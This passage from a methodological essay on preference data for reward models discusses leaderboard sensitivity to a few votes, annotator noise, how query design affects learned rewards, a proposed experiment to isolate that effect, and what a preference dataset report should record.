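The two Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them put it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets have a large influence because a loss lowers a model's score in proportion to its predicted chance of winning. A loss by a 90% favourite has almost twice the effect of a loss in an even match, so comparisons with weak opponents make a ranking more sensitive to odd votes.

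This is a worst case, because an adversary would have to know which two votes to delete, and it mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. MT-bench rankings are more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The study didn't test reward models. The same procedure would work for a linear reward, which is also a logistic regression, but this doesn't imply that deleting two labels could change a large network's ranking.

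Annotators add noise even when the panel doesn't change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. People who picked their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So two annotators who agree on only 68% of comparisons may have the same tastes. Because the sample is small, the measured 68% could easily be off by 10 points.

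Changing the annotator can have larger effects. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a reward model that scored higher on the reward-model benchmark, and the models fine-tuned on its labels were much worse.

### The evidence on query design

No study appears to have isolated the effect of query design on a large reward model's scores. Melikidze and colleagues come closest. The selection rules that used their judge differed only in which pairs they chose. Across those rules, the gains on the reward-model benchmark had a spread of 0.115, ten times the standard deviation across training seeds.

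Treating that spread as the effect of design has two problems. First, benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether two rewards disagree, since they can score equally well and make different mistakes. Second, the gains also varied for reasons other than design. The best rule, DeltaUCB, gained 0.339 in the main comparison but averaged 0.282 over five later runs that tested stability, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The drop of 0.057 is five times the standard deviation of those runs, so something besides the seed must have changed.

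The ranking of designs also depends on the measure of success. One design always paired a large Qwen model's response with a small one's and labelled the large model's response as better without asking the judge. It gave the largest average gain after DPO, 0.137, but the smallest gain for reward modelling, 0.100. The labels changed along with the pairs, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of pairs either.

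*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* trained linear rewards on a frozen language model under several rules for selecting comparisons, then used each reward to choose the best of eight responses. Across 50 random seeds, the quality of the chosen responses differed between rules. But each seed also drew a new division of the data, and the study again measured quality rather than how much the rewards disagreed. Bakshi and colleagues say it is unresolved whether their findings about leaderboards carry over to reward models.

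### An experiment that would isolate it

A team could settle the question by labelling every pair first and imposing the designs afterwards:

1. Choose 500 prompts with six responses each, which gives 7,500 pairs. Have 20 people from one panel judge each pair, for 150,000 labels in all.
2. Write down two query designs, such as equal frequencies and a star around one response.
3. Train a reward model for each design on the same labels, changing only the weight of each pair. A pair that a design leaves out gets zero weight.
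4. Repeat with ten seeds, using the same ten for both designs.
5. Compare the models' reward gaps on new responses to the same prompts and to new ones.

Both arms then use the same annotators, labels and seeds. The team can resample the 20 people and train again to see how much the particular labels matter.

The analysis should subtract the disagreement that exists within each design. If a gap has mean m_1 and variance v_1 across runs of the first design, and m_2 and v_2 across independent runs of the second, the average squared difference between two runs from different designs is

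(m_1 − m_2)² + v_1 + v_2.

The average squared difference between two runs is 2v_1 under the first design and 2v_2 under the second. Subtracting the mean of these two figures from the average squared difference between runs of different designs leaves (m_1 − m_2)², the effect of the design.

In the three-response example, suppose one team compares all pairs equally and another compares only the pairs that include y3, each with fresh labels. The difference in design contributes (1.237 − 0.319)² = 0.84 to the squared difference between the teams' estimates of the reward gap between y1 and y2. Sampling noise adds about 0.34 with 100 labels per team but only 0.003 with 10,000, while the contribution from the design stays at 0.84.

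As a control, the team should also replace the human labels with simulated choices from a single Bradley–Terry reward and rerun the experiment. Any remaining difference between designs must come from noise or the network's limits, because the simulated people share one reward. If the difference is much larger with human labels, misspecification is the likely cause.

### What a dataset report should state

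Other teams can run these tests, or refit the reward for a different purpose, only if the dataset comes with the right information. For a dataset of 75,000 comparisons, the entries might look like this:

| What to state | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| How the team generated candidates | Four responses per prompt from the current model and one from each of two older models; no pair with a length ratio above 1.5 | Working out each source's share after filtering |
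| Pair counts | 62,000 between two current responses, 9,000 between current and old, 4,000 between two old | Finding missing links and rare kinds of pair |
| Selection rule and probabilities | 80% closest split, 20% random, with the probability recorded in each row | Reweighting to another target |
| Stopping rule | 75,000 labels, fixed in advance | Ruling out a stop at a convenient result |
| Annotator identifiers | A code for each person, without names | Separating noise from disagreement |
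| Weights | One-third for each kind of pair, no cap, effective sample size about 24,000 | Reproducing the fit |
| Intended target | The reward that fits the three kinds of pair equally well | Judging whether the design suits the purpose |

The counts should describe the final dataset, after any filtering. If responses recur, the report should also give counts for individual pairs. Averages over a whole dataset can hide a prompt category with no comparisons between good answers.

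The intended target is the most important entry, because the others can't show whether a dependence on the queries is a fault. A team that wants to know how often a response beats the current model's usual output has a reason to compare against that output often. If the team doesn't state its target, a reader can't tell whether it chose those comparisons deliberately or the pipeline happened to produce them.

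When the annotator is a language model, its identifier should include the version, instructions and scoring method. Melikidze and colleagues tested one judge on about 61,000 existing comparisons. The judge gave the preferred response the higher score 76.7% of the time when it scored directly and 73.5% when it reasoned first, so the model's name alone would not be enough to reproduce the labels.
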